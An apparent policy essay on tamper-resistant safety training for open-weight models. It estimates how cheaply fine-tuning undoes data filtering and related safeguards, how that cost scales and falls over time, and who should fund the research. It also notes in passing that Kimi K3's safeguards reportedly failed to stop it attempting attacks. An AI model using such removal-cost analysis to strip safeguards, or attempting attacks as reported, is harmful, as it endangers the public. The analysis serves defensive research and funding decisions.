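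### What it costs to keep an attacker out for three years

Even if every capable developer adopted deep safety training, the safeguard would last only until attackers could afford to remove it, and the cost of removing it falls every year.

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a model with 6.9 billion weights, cost $200 by a rough estimate. Maiwald and colleagues arrive at a lower figure. Their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so one run needs at most ten chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour. The calculation below uses the higher figure, which if anything overstates the safeguard's protection.

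Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of about 4.2 each year (1.4 × 3).

If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that must still cost more than B dollars to remove after t years has to cost this much today:

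C = B × gᵗ

For a budget of $10,000 and a target of three years, this gives:

| Fall in cost per year | Fall over three years | Removal cost needed today | Compared with $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (hardware only) | 2.7 times | $27,000 | 137 times as much |
| 4.2 times (hardware and algorithms) | 74 times | $741,000 | 3,700 times as much |

On the faster trend, a safeguard would have to cost more than $700,000 to remove today to stop someone with $10,000 from removing it three years from now. Both gaps are four times as wide if we start from Maiwald and colleagues' $50.

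The faster trend probably overstates how quickly the cost of unlocking a given model falls, because better algorithms mostly make new models cheaper to train. Someone who downloaded Kimi in 2026 will benefit in 2029 from cheaper chips and better fine-tuning methods, but not from advances in architecture, because the model's design is fixed. The 4.2 figure applies better to an attacker who gives up on the old model and builds a new one. The figure could also be too low. If costs fell eightfold a year, the amount needed today would be about $5 million.

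The $10,000 budget is just as debatable. A group that can pay for a laboratory, equipment and trained staff won't be deterred by another $10,000 for computing. Someone with only a few hundred dollars may never manage to make a weapon, with or without a model. A price barrier matters mainly for people in between, and nobody knows how many there are. Since one person can unlock a model for everyone, the relevant budget may be that of the richest person willing to do it.

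But the calculation covers only computing. The attacker also needs suitable training data and enough skill to use it. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates exclude the cost of finding and preparing data. This hardly matters for viral proteins, because most of the sequences are public, but it might matter a good deal for a subject whose useful documents are scattered or secret. Skill is unlikely to remain much of an obstacle, because AI agents increasingly do this kind of engineering.

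### Whether bigger models cost more to unlock

The $200 figure comes from a small model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen, more than 400 times as many. One simple way to relate the two is a power law:

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the removal cost for a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for a model with N weights. The exponent k describes how the cost grows with size. If k is 0, every model costs the same to unlock. If k is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much. This happens if the attacker needs the same amount of text for both models, because the larger one takes about ten times as much computing to process each word. If k is more than 1, larger models also need more text.

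Take a model with 700 billion weights, 100 times as many as a 7-billion-weight model that costs $200 to unlock. To reach the $741,000 in the table, k must satisfy

$200 × 100ᵏ = $741,000

100ᵏ ≈ 3,700

k = log(3,700) / log(100) ≈ 1.78

With only the hardware trend, the required k is 1.07. The target is easier to meet with a larger model. At Kimi's size, the required k is about 1.36 on the faster trend and 0.81 on the slower one.

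When biosecurity researchers first made this calculation, they knew of no published measurements of k for any safeguard. They saw reasons to fear that k was low. Larger models learn more from each example, so an attacker might need less text. A large model might also work out the missing knowledge from related subjects.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 now make rough estimates possible. Glarou and Jaggi counted the medical text needed to undo filtering and DETER, their method of suppressing a subject during pretraining, in models of four sizes. Maiwald and colleagues measured the computing power needed to undo virus filtering, in exaFLOPs (a billion billion arithmetic operations). It took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs for a model with 150 million weights, 4.1 to 4.6 for one with 650 million, and 14 to 24 for one with 3 billion. Fitting the formula to the smallest and largest model in each range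 gives these values:

| Safeguard and test | Range of model sizes | Approximate k |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, predicting medical text | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 0.9 |
| Token filtering, predicting medical text | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1.2 |
| DETER, predicting medical text | 113 million to 1.03 billion | 1.8 |
| Virus filtering, predicting protein sequences | 150 million to 3 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 |
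| Virus filtering, predicting protein sequences | 650 million to 3 billion | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Virus filtering, predicting mutations | 650 million to 3 billion | 0.9 to 1.6 |

These results make the worst outcomes look less likely, since the cost of removal rises with model size in every row. Maiwald and colleagues had expected that larger models might recover from less data. They found that larger models did learn faster from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had left them further behind, and the wider gap outweighed the faster learning.

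For ordinary document filtering, though, the growth looks too slow. With a k of 0.9, it would miss the target for a 700-billion-weight model on either trend. DETER's k of 1.8 is about what the harder target requires, even though the method is simple.

But that means little on its own, because the formula also needs a starting cost, and DETER's is tiny. Using the chip price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the attack on Glarou and Jaggi's largest DETER model would cost about four cents. If k stayed near 1.8 up to a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the cost would rise to roughly $50,000. That would meet the three-year target if hardware alone improved, but on the faster trend the cost would fall below $10,000 in little more than a year. The $50,000 estimate also extends a line through four points to a model nearly 3,000 times larger than the last of them. Changing k by 0.25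 in either direction changes the estimated cost about sevenfold.

There are other reasons for caution. The tests measure how well a model predicts medical text or viral proteins, and nobody knows how that relates to its ability to help with a weapon. Glarou and Jaggi say their results do not show that the trend extends to larger models or to hazardous knowledge. Many of the largest open models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them cheaper to fine-tune than their total size suggests.

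### The ceiling on any safeguard

Even a perfect method protects a model only until attackers can afford to train an equivalent one from scratch, and the cost of doing so is falling too. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and cost an estimated $10 million to train. If that cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, training an equivalent model will cost less than $100,000 in a little over three years and less than $10,000 in about five. After that, no safeguard on a model like Evo 2 could stop an attacker with $10,000, who could train an equivalent model instead. If only the hardware trend continues, the cost will stay above $100,000 for more than thirteen years, so how long a safeguard can work depends heavily on which trend holds.

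The real ceiling is probably lower, because most pretraining data is irrelevant to any particular misuse and an attacker needs only the relevant part. The attacker could train a smaller, more specialised model, or further train an unprotected general model on the missing subject.

Deep safety training can't make misusing a model cost more than training an equivalent one from scratch. That limit matters less for the largest language models, because training one costs far more than nearly any criminal could pay. This suggests concentrating on large models. Deep safety training for a small model may stop casual misuse, but it can't make misuse unaffordable to a serious attacker for long.

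Maiwald and colleagues suggest a way to hinder attackers that does not depend on computing. Their models did not easily generalise from one family of viruses to another, so they needed proteins from a particular family to predict it well. If governments or database operators restricted access to the most dangerous data, an attacker would have to obtain that data as well as pay for chips, and better algorithms would not make it easier to get. Restrictions could protect knowledge that scientists have yet to produce, but not sequences that are already public.

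These calculations all assume that nobody offers an equally capable model without the safeguard. If one developer that hasn't adopted it is 84 days behind, the safeguard gives 84 days of protection against an attacker with $10,000, whether it costs $700,000 or $70 million to remove. Until nearly every developer adopts, making a reasonably strong method much stronger adds little protection against determined attackers, while persuading the most capable remaining non-adopter could add months.

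### When a safeguard encourages riskier releases

Partial adoption could achieve little, but it could also do harm through risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. Just as a driver may go a little faster when wearing a seatbelt, a developer with a data filter may publish a model it would otherwise have kept private.

The effect is easy to express. Let p be the probability that a developer publishes a dangerous model without a safeguard, and q the higher probability that it publishes the model with one. Let e be the share of the harm that the safeguard removes. The safeguard increases expected harm if

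q × (1 − e) > p

Suppose the safeguard removes 5% of the harm, as in the invented example, and the developer had a 90% chance of publishing without it. If the safeguard raises that chance to 95%, expected harm as a share of the harm from an unprotected release is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is no lower than without the safeguard. A safeguard that removed half the harm would be worthwhile even if it made publication certain. The main concern is therefore weak safeguards that people believe are strong.

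*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a more general version of this problem, in which two rival states race to deploy a new technology. Each state learns more over time. At any point it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the most powerful version gives a state its best chance of winning, but it also carries the greatest risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states.

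In one of their examples, the states' behaviour depends on the chance that each deployment of the most powerful version causes a disaster. If this chance is below about 17%, both states always deploy that version. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold off. Above 20%, the leader holds off too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy the weaker version. If safety research cuts the chance from 21% to 16%, each deployment becomes safer, but both states then deploy the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall risk of disaster goes up.

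Further safety research does reduce the total risk when states already deploy everything they have, because they can't become more reckless. In this model, making the most powerful version safer is certain to help only when the states would deploy it at every stage anyway. Hostility between them makes that more likely, because bitter rivals deploy even when the risk is high, so improving safety does less to encourage deployment.

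A related model is closer to the case of a lab that publishes its method. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains work by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe on competing AI companies. Each company chooses a balance between safety and performance, and then someone discovers a better safety method and shares it with everyone. The companies could keep the same performance at lower risk, but competition pushes them to trade some of the added safety for more performance, and this can cancel the whole benefit.

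In the model, total risk rises only if the new method works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the competition. Modeling Cooperation considers these assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Losing part of the benefit is much more plausible than an increase in total risk.

The model also has a case in which sharing always helps, which is when companies already operate at the "performance boundary", the point beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. These companies gain nothing by accepting more risk, so a safety improvement makes them safer. Safety research may therefore be most useful when companies are not very safety-conscious to begin with.

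This supports the usual reply to worries about risk compensation, which is that most open releases would happen anyway. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights soon after two governments reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek and Z.ai also routinely publish the weights of their main models. In the inequality, p is already close to 1 for these companies, so q can't be much higher. A filter would make their releases safer without causing many new ones.

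Data filtering also gives a developer little opportunity to trade safety for performance, because it doesn't help anyone build a more capable model, whereas a method for controlling a powerful AI might. If filtering did lead a developer to take more risk, it would have to be in deciding whether to publish a model.

That decision is uncertain for some models. DeepSeek's new policy requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable before the company publishes any model as capable as the leading closed ones, and a filter could supply that evidence. OpenAI might publish a stronger successor to gpt-oss if it thought a safeguard would hold. Governments that thought the problem was under control could similarly drop a planned restriction or spend less on checking DNA orders. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max is a less likely example, since a company may keep its best model private simply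 to sell access to it.

Releasing a filtered model gives attackers nothing new if an unprotected model of equal ability is already available. The greatest risk comes when a developer releases a model well ahead of all other open models because it trusts a safeguard that turns out to cost $200 to remove. Developers can guard against this by attacking the filtered model themselves and deciding whether to release it based on what it can do afterwards.

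*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom)* argues that uneven adoption could also backfire. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Without regulation, cautious labs would adopt new safety methods and slow down, while reckless labs would ignore the methods and pull ahead. Labs with better models also improve faster, so the lead would grow, and the most capable developer would be more reckless than whichever developer would otherwise have led.

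The argument depends on the claim that adoption slows a developer down. A data filter that uses less than 1% of the training budget should hardly do so. But a developer that adopted a method like TAR, which made its test model worse at unrelated subjects, might well lose its lead. The best non-adopter would then no longer be months behind, and adoption would have removed the delay that was supposed to be its main benefit.

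## Whether closed labs are the right ones to fund and do the research

Deep safety training research has so far depended on closed labs less than the case for funding might suggest, although Anthropic has become an important contributor. Papers on the subject list where their authors worked and often who supplied the computing power, which gives some idea of this dependence.

### Who did the work and who paid

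Anthropic recently contributed to GRAM, a method described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026). GRAM adds small modules to a model and, during pretraining, steers much of what the model learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology, into one of them. The developer can then switch that module off and keep the rest of the model. Eight of the paper's eleven authors work at the company AE Studio and two at Anthropic, which also provided computing power for the larger experiments.

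| Work | Year | Where the authors worked | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 2024 | Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), UC Berkeley and others | Center for AI Safety; a university supercomputer funded by the US government |
| O'Brien and colleagues (document filtering) | 2025 | EleutherAI, AISI, Oxford | Chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave; a British academic cluster; a Cambridge fellowship |
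| Anthropic's document filter | 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Shilov and colleagues (removable weights) | 2025 | Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Imperial College London, Edinburgh, Constellation | Anthropic's fellowship programme |
| Rathi and Radford (token filtering) | 2026 | Anthropic, Stanford; one independent | Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers |
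| Roland and colleagues (GRAM) | 2026 | AE Studio, Anthropic; one independent | Anthropic (computing power) |
| Maiwald and colleagues (virus filtering) | 2026 | AISI, Oxford, SecureBio, Broad Institute; some independent | British government (computing power) |
| Glarou and Jaggi (DETER) | 2026 | EPFL, a Swiss university | No funder named |

Inventing a method doesn't require a closed lab. Researchers outside the closed labs produced both the leading demonstration of filtering and DETER, which two people tested on no more than five chips at a time.

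Anthropic's staff or fellows worked on half of these projects, though, and no other closed lab appears in the table. OpenAI's main contribution, the hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss, tested the model but did not protect it. Even within Anthropic the group is small. Alex Cloud and Cem Anil, for example, helped write both papers on removable parts of a model. If Anthropic lost interest, a good share of the field's experienced people would stop doing this work, or at least need a new employer to continue it.

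### The price of a realistic experiment

The strongest argument for involving closed labs is that they can train very large models. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for pretraining at six operations for each weight and each token. Maiwald and colleagues' assumptions imply that an H100 chip gets through about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and costs $4 to rent for that hour. One pretraining run then costs roughly

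6 × N × D ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁸) × $4

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The last two rows below are hypothetical models trained on 20 tokens per weight.

| Pretraining run | Weights | Tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GRAM model | 5 billion | 100 billion | $10,000 |
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | $76,000 |
| A model ten times larger | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $2 million |
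| A model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold (10²⁵ operations) | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | $33 million |

These figures leave out salaries and failed attempts. A proper experiment also needs at least two training runs, one with the safeguard and one without. A pair of 70-billion-weight models would cost about $4 million, which a government or a large foundation could easily pay. A pair of models at the European threshold would cost about $67 million, more than the research budget in the invented example.

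Few organisations could spend $67 million on such a test, but some of those that could are open-weight developers. Alibaba and Meta, for example, can train very large models. The main requirement is a lot of computing power, which a developer can have whether or not it publishes weights.

A lab's wealth also doesn't guarantee that its researchers get to use it. Rathi is affiliated with Anthropic, yet Rathi and Radford write that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. They used at most eight chips for their largest models. Anthropic's help with GRAM was also modest in dollar terms. At the prices above, the final scaling runs would have cost about $50,000, plus the cost of searching for good settings.

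A closed lab could test a model whose training data it has already filtered, which would be much cheaper than training a new pair of models. Rathi and Radford say that most frontier labs already do some basic data filtering. The lab could fine-tune a copy of its model on the missing subject and publish how quickly the knowledge returned. Repeating the longest attack from *Deep Ignorance* on a model with 290 billion weights would cost less than $2,000 in chip time. Without an unfiltered version of the same model, the lab would have to judge recovery against an older model or an outside one, which would make the result less precise. Other developers would still learn far more from it than from most model cards.

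### Knowledge of what is dangerous

Deciding well what a filter should remove takes expensive expertise. O'Brien and colleagues relied on WMDP, a public set of documents and test questions on subjects related to weapons. It cost more than $200,000 to make, and it is a fairly harmless proxy for the dangerous knowledge itself.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier for its own services that detects worrying questions about nuclear technology, which it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency knows what a weapons designer would need, and Anthropic knows what people ask a chatbot. A university would struggle to get either kind of knowledge. This knowledge is much harder to replace than computing power, because a funder can rent more chips but cannot buy the experience a lab gains from years of attempted misuse.

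More expertise will help with some harms more than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature. The main obstacles are standards, adoption and safeguards that people can remove. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For these harms, a closed lab might do more good by helping developers adopt shared filters than by paying for another training method.

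### What closed labs have paid for

Closed labs fund outside safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced its AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. OpenAI announced another $10 million in grants that December for research on aligning AI systems smarter than people. In July 2025, AISI launched the Alignment Project with £15 million and backers that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026.

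None of these programmes has tamper resistance as its main purpose. The Alignment Project aims to keep AI systems to their intended behaviour, so it could reasonably support work on durable honesty, but a virology filter would fit less well. The four sums total roughly $48 million, which would not have paid for one pair of models at the European threshold even if the funders had spent all of it on deep safety training.

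The fellowship programme has probably done more for this field than any of the grants. It brings in people from outside and gives them experienced advisers, so it increases the number of researchers as well as paying them.

### Reasons for a lab to refuse

Open-weight models compete with closed ones, usually at a lower price, and a safer version of Moonshot's Kimi might win customers who now pay for Claude or ChatGPT. How much this should worry a closed lab depends on what the research protects. Publishing a filter for dangerous biology would hardly help Moonshot sell anything, but publishing a way to keep a model honest after fine-tuning would improve rivals' products.

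Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". Their contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, although contributing to a report does not commit an employer to anything. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property, which could easily include the details of how a lab prepares its training data.

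The shortage of researchers is a better reason for a closed lab to refuse this work. A person who understands both pretraining and misuse could instead work on the lab's own next model, which may be more capable than any open one. If that model is also more dangerous, its safety should come first. A lab can reduce the demand on its own researchers by supporting outsiders, as Anthropic did with AE Studio, but advising them still takes some of its experts' time.

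### What the lab gets back

Closed labs have some interest in preventing a disaster with an open-weight model, because the resulting blame and new rules could affect the whole industry. That interest is weak, since the rules might fall hardest on their competitors.

The more direct benefit is protection for the lab's own models. Thieves who stole a closed model's weights could run it without the company's filters, and if they posted it online, it would become the most capable open-weight model. An employee with access to the weights could also misuse them. Theft and insider misuse would both be less serious if the model had never learned the dangerous subject.

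The value of this insurance is easy to write down. If t is the chance of theft or insider misuse, D is what it would cost the lab, and r is the share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, the insurance is worth

t × D × r

In the invented example, a lab that funded the research alone ended up $35 million short. With a safeguard that prevents 5% of the loss, as in that example, insurance would fill the gap only if the expected loss, t × D, were at least $700 million, for instance a 7% chance of a $10 billion loss. If the safeguard prevented half the loss, a 0.7% chance of the same loss would be enough. A lab could therefore justify paying for a strong method out of self-interest, but probably not for one like those available now.

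The insurance also protects least against the most likely thieves. A thief such as a foreign intelligence service, which can steal weights from a well-guarded company, probably also has the resources to fine-tune the safety training away. Current methods are better suited to stopping an ordinary employee acting alone.

GRAM offers a private return that doesn't depend on a theft. Roland and colleagues designed it mainly for companies that host their own models and want to give different customers different abilities. A vaccine laboratory could use the model with the virology module on, while everyone else used it with the module off. A company that wanted five versions would have to train five models with data filtering, but GRAM produces them all in one run, and its four modules can be combined in 16 ways. Roland and colleagues also mention open-weight release as a possible use, in which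 the developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing.

However, research a lab does for its own reasons may not suit open-weight developers. A hosted model mostly has to withstand attacks from customers, who never hold the weights. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, which they say represents a limited adversary. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. A closed lab could be satisfied with GRAM long before anyone knew whether it would protect a published model. Roland and colleagues also warn that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid.

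Closed labs get some of the benefit of this research themselves, so a funder should not assume that they need to be paid for all of it. Outside money would help most with work that the labs have no reason of their own to do. That is probably research on resisting long attacks by people who have the weights, and on methods that smaller developers can use without help.

### Would a rival trust the method?

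Moonshot and DeepSeek have reasons to be wary of safety methods from American closed labs. Anthropic declined to sign the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, and the American government has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. A closed lab could also gain commercially if its open-weight competitors adopted some safeguards. A filter that removed hacking knowledge would make Chinese models less attractive to businesses, and an open-weight developer might suspect that the closed lab intended this.

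There is some evidence that such distrust does not prevent scientific agreement. Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.ai helped to write, recommends data filtering and cites both Anthropic's study and *Deep Ignorance* in support. Recommending a method is easier than using it, but Z.ai was evidently willing to rely on a closed competitor's results.

Developers can also check a method for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues, Shilov and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi have all published code. Moonshot could run a filter on its own data, read a sample of what the filter removed and train a small model on the rest. A dataset or trained classifier is harder to inspect than code, so a lab that wants rivals to use its work should also publish the method used to make them.

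A developer could check the code and still worry about politics. If filtering becomes common, governments may make it a condition of release, and a company that helped establish it would have contributed to a rule that restricts its own releases. A neutral publisher might ease this concern. Singapore organised the meeting that led to the consensus report, whose steering committee includes people from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Lab and the Frontier Model Forum. The list of contributors names no one from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, so the companies whose trust matters most apparently did not take part.

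### The danger of publishing a good filter

A filter that recognises dangerous documents can help someone collect them. The documents it flags are also close to what an attacker would want for fine-tuning, because they were kept out of the model's training data.

O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data could become the main obstacle for attackers, potentially costing tens of thousands of dollars. Their filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips, or roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour. Someone with the finished filter could search the same public corpus for that amount, or search part of it for much less. The result would include many harmless documents, but it might still save an attacker a good deal of expert work.

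Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents they had filtered out, even though these were only a proxy for dangerous material. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their model weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code because they considered their main finding, that filtering takes few resources to reverse, a possible hazard. Glarou and Jaggi avoided most of the problem by suppressing knowledge of ordinary medicine.

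That last approach works well for research on training methods. DETER's code contains nothing about weapons, and a developer can apply it to any subject. But the developer then has to build its own list of dangerous topics, which is one of the expensive steps a closed lab was supposed to do for it.

A lab could share the sensitive part privately with established developers. People already have to apply for the WMDP biology documents. Private sharing is reasonable for a few dozen companies, but it excludes small developers and makes the method less of a public good. American officials might also object to giving a Chinese company a classifier based on nuclear secrets. For subjects like that, each government may have to help its own developers.

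Publishing a filter is least hazardous when the information in it is already easy to find. Most virus sequences are public, for instance, so a biologist would learn very little from a list of virus families. The hazard is greatest when a filter brings together facts that experts had not already collected in one place. A funder could reasonably publish the low-hazard filters, share the high-hazard ones privately, and pay for general training methods in either case.

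### Who else could pay

Governments are the most obvious alternative. AISI staff worked on two of the eight projects in the table, and the British government supplied the computing power for one. A government also represents many of the people who would be harmed, so it captures more of the benefit than a company does. A few million dollars would pay for tests on models ten times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Beyond that size, a government would probably need a company's cooperation, since governments do not train frontier models.

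Chinese public funding might be especially effective. Moonshot would probably accept a method from the Shanghai AI Lab more readily than one from Anthropic or from AISI, which had publicly reported that Kimi K3's safeguards were weak. The Shanghai lab has already shaped practice through its risk framework, which DeepSeek's policy cites.

Philanthropists can act faster and support people who don't work for a company. The Center for AI Safety helped pay for TAR, and a fellowship partly supported O'Brien. Foundations have rarely spent tens of millions of dollars on a single training experiment, but one could. In October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. The $50 million in the invented example would be 0.2% of that. The foundation's money is partly tied to a closed lab's, so it might meet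 some of the same distrust.

A pooled industry fund would spread the cost, but any company could stay out and still use the results. American nuclear companies avoided this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year to inspect one another's plants, and every American operator joined. They all answered to one regulator, and they knew it could close every plant after another accident anywhere. AI developers in San Francisco and Beijing share no such regulator. A fund limited to a few American labs would be easier to sustain, but it would leave out the companies meant to use its work.

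Open-weight developers could also pay for the research themselves. They would find it easiest to trust results they had funded, and some of them are rich. Nvidia may have the strongest reason to pay, because it publishes models and also sells chips to people who run other developers' models. A broad ban on open weights would hurt its sales no matter which developer caused it. Tse and colleagues cite Nvidia's July 2026 announcement of an Open Secure AI Alliance, which might be a natural place to seek funding.

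Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without material on cyberattacks, which shows that an open-weight developer can make a full-scale comparison without outside help. That model has about 375 times as many weights as the one on which Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR. The comparison lacked a test of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the lost skill, and an outside funder could offer to pay for that test next time.
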